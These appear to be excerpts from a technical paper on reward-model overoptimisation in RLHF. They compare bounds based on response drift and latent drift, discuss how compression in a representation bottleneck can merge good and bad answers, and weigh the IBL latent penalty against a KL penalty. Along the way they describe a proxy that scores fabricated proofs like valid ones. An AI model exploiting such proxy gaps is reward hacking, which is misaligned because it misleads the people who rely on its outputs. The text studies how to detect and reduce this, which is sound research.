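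When this condition holds, compression can strengthen the guarantee considerably. Suppose the proxy has risen by 3, response drift is 8 nats, latent drift is 2 nats and both error scales are 1. The bound from response drift guarantees only that the true reward falls by no more than 1, while the bound from latent drift guarantees that it rises by at least 1 − δ.

Heavier compression tends to reduce latent drift, but it also gives more kinds of response the same representation, which can increase δ. If the representation is empty, latent drift is zero and the proxy is constant, but δ can be as large as the whole range of the true reward. The bottleneck objective does not measure δ, because it scores a representation only against the preference labels. It therefore gave a better score to the earlier representation that merged good short answers with bad long ones.

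The proxy scores A and B equally, as it did the valid and fabricated proofs earlier, and a KL penalty on responses favours A. IBL, the latent-distance penalty proposed by Miao and colleagues, penalises A and B equally, so training could reach whichever is easier to learn. This is a reason to keep a weak KL penalty alongside IBL, but Miao and colleagues compared the two penalties only as alternatives.

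Developers could estimate δ by pairing responses from the trained policy with responses from the reference policy that answer the same prompt and have nearly the same representation. Experts with enough time to check the facts would then compare the two responses in each pair. If they consistently preferred the reference policy's responses, that would suggest δ is well above zero.
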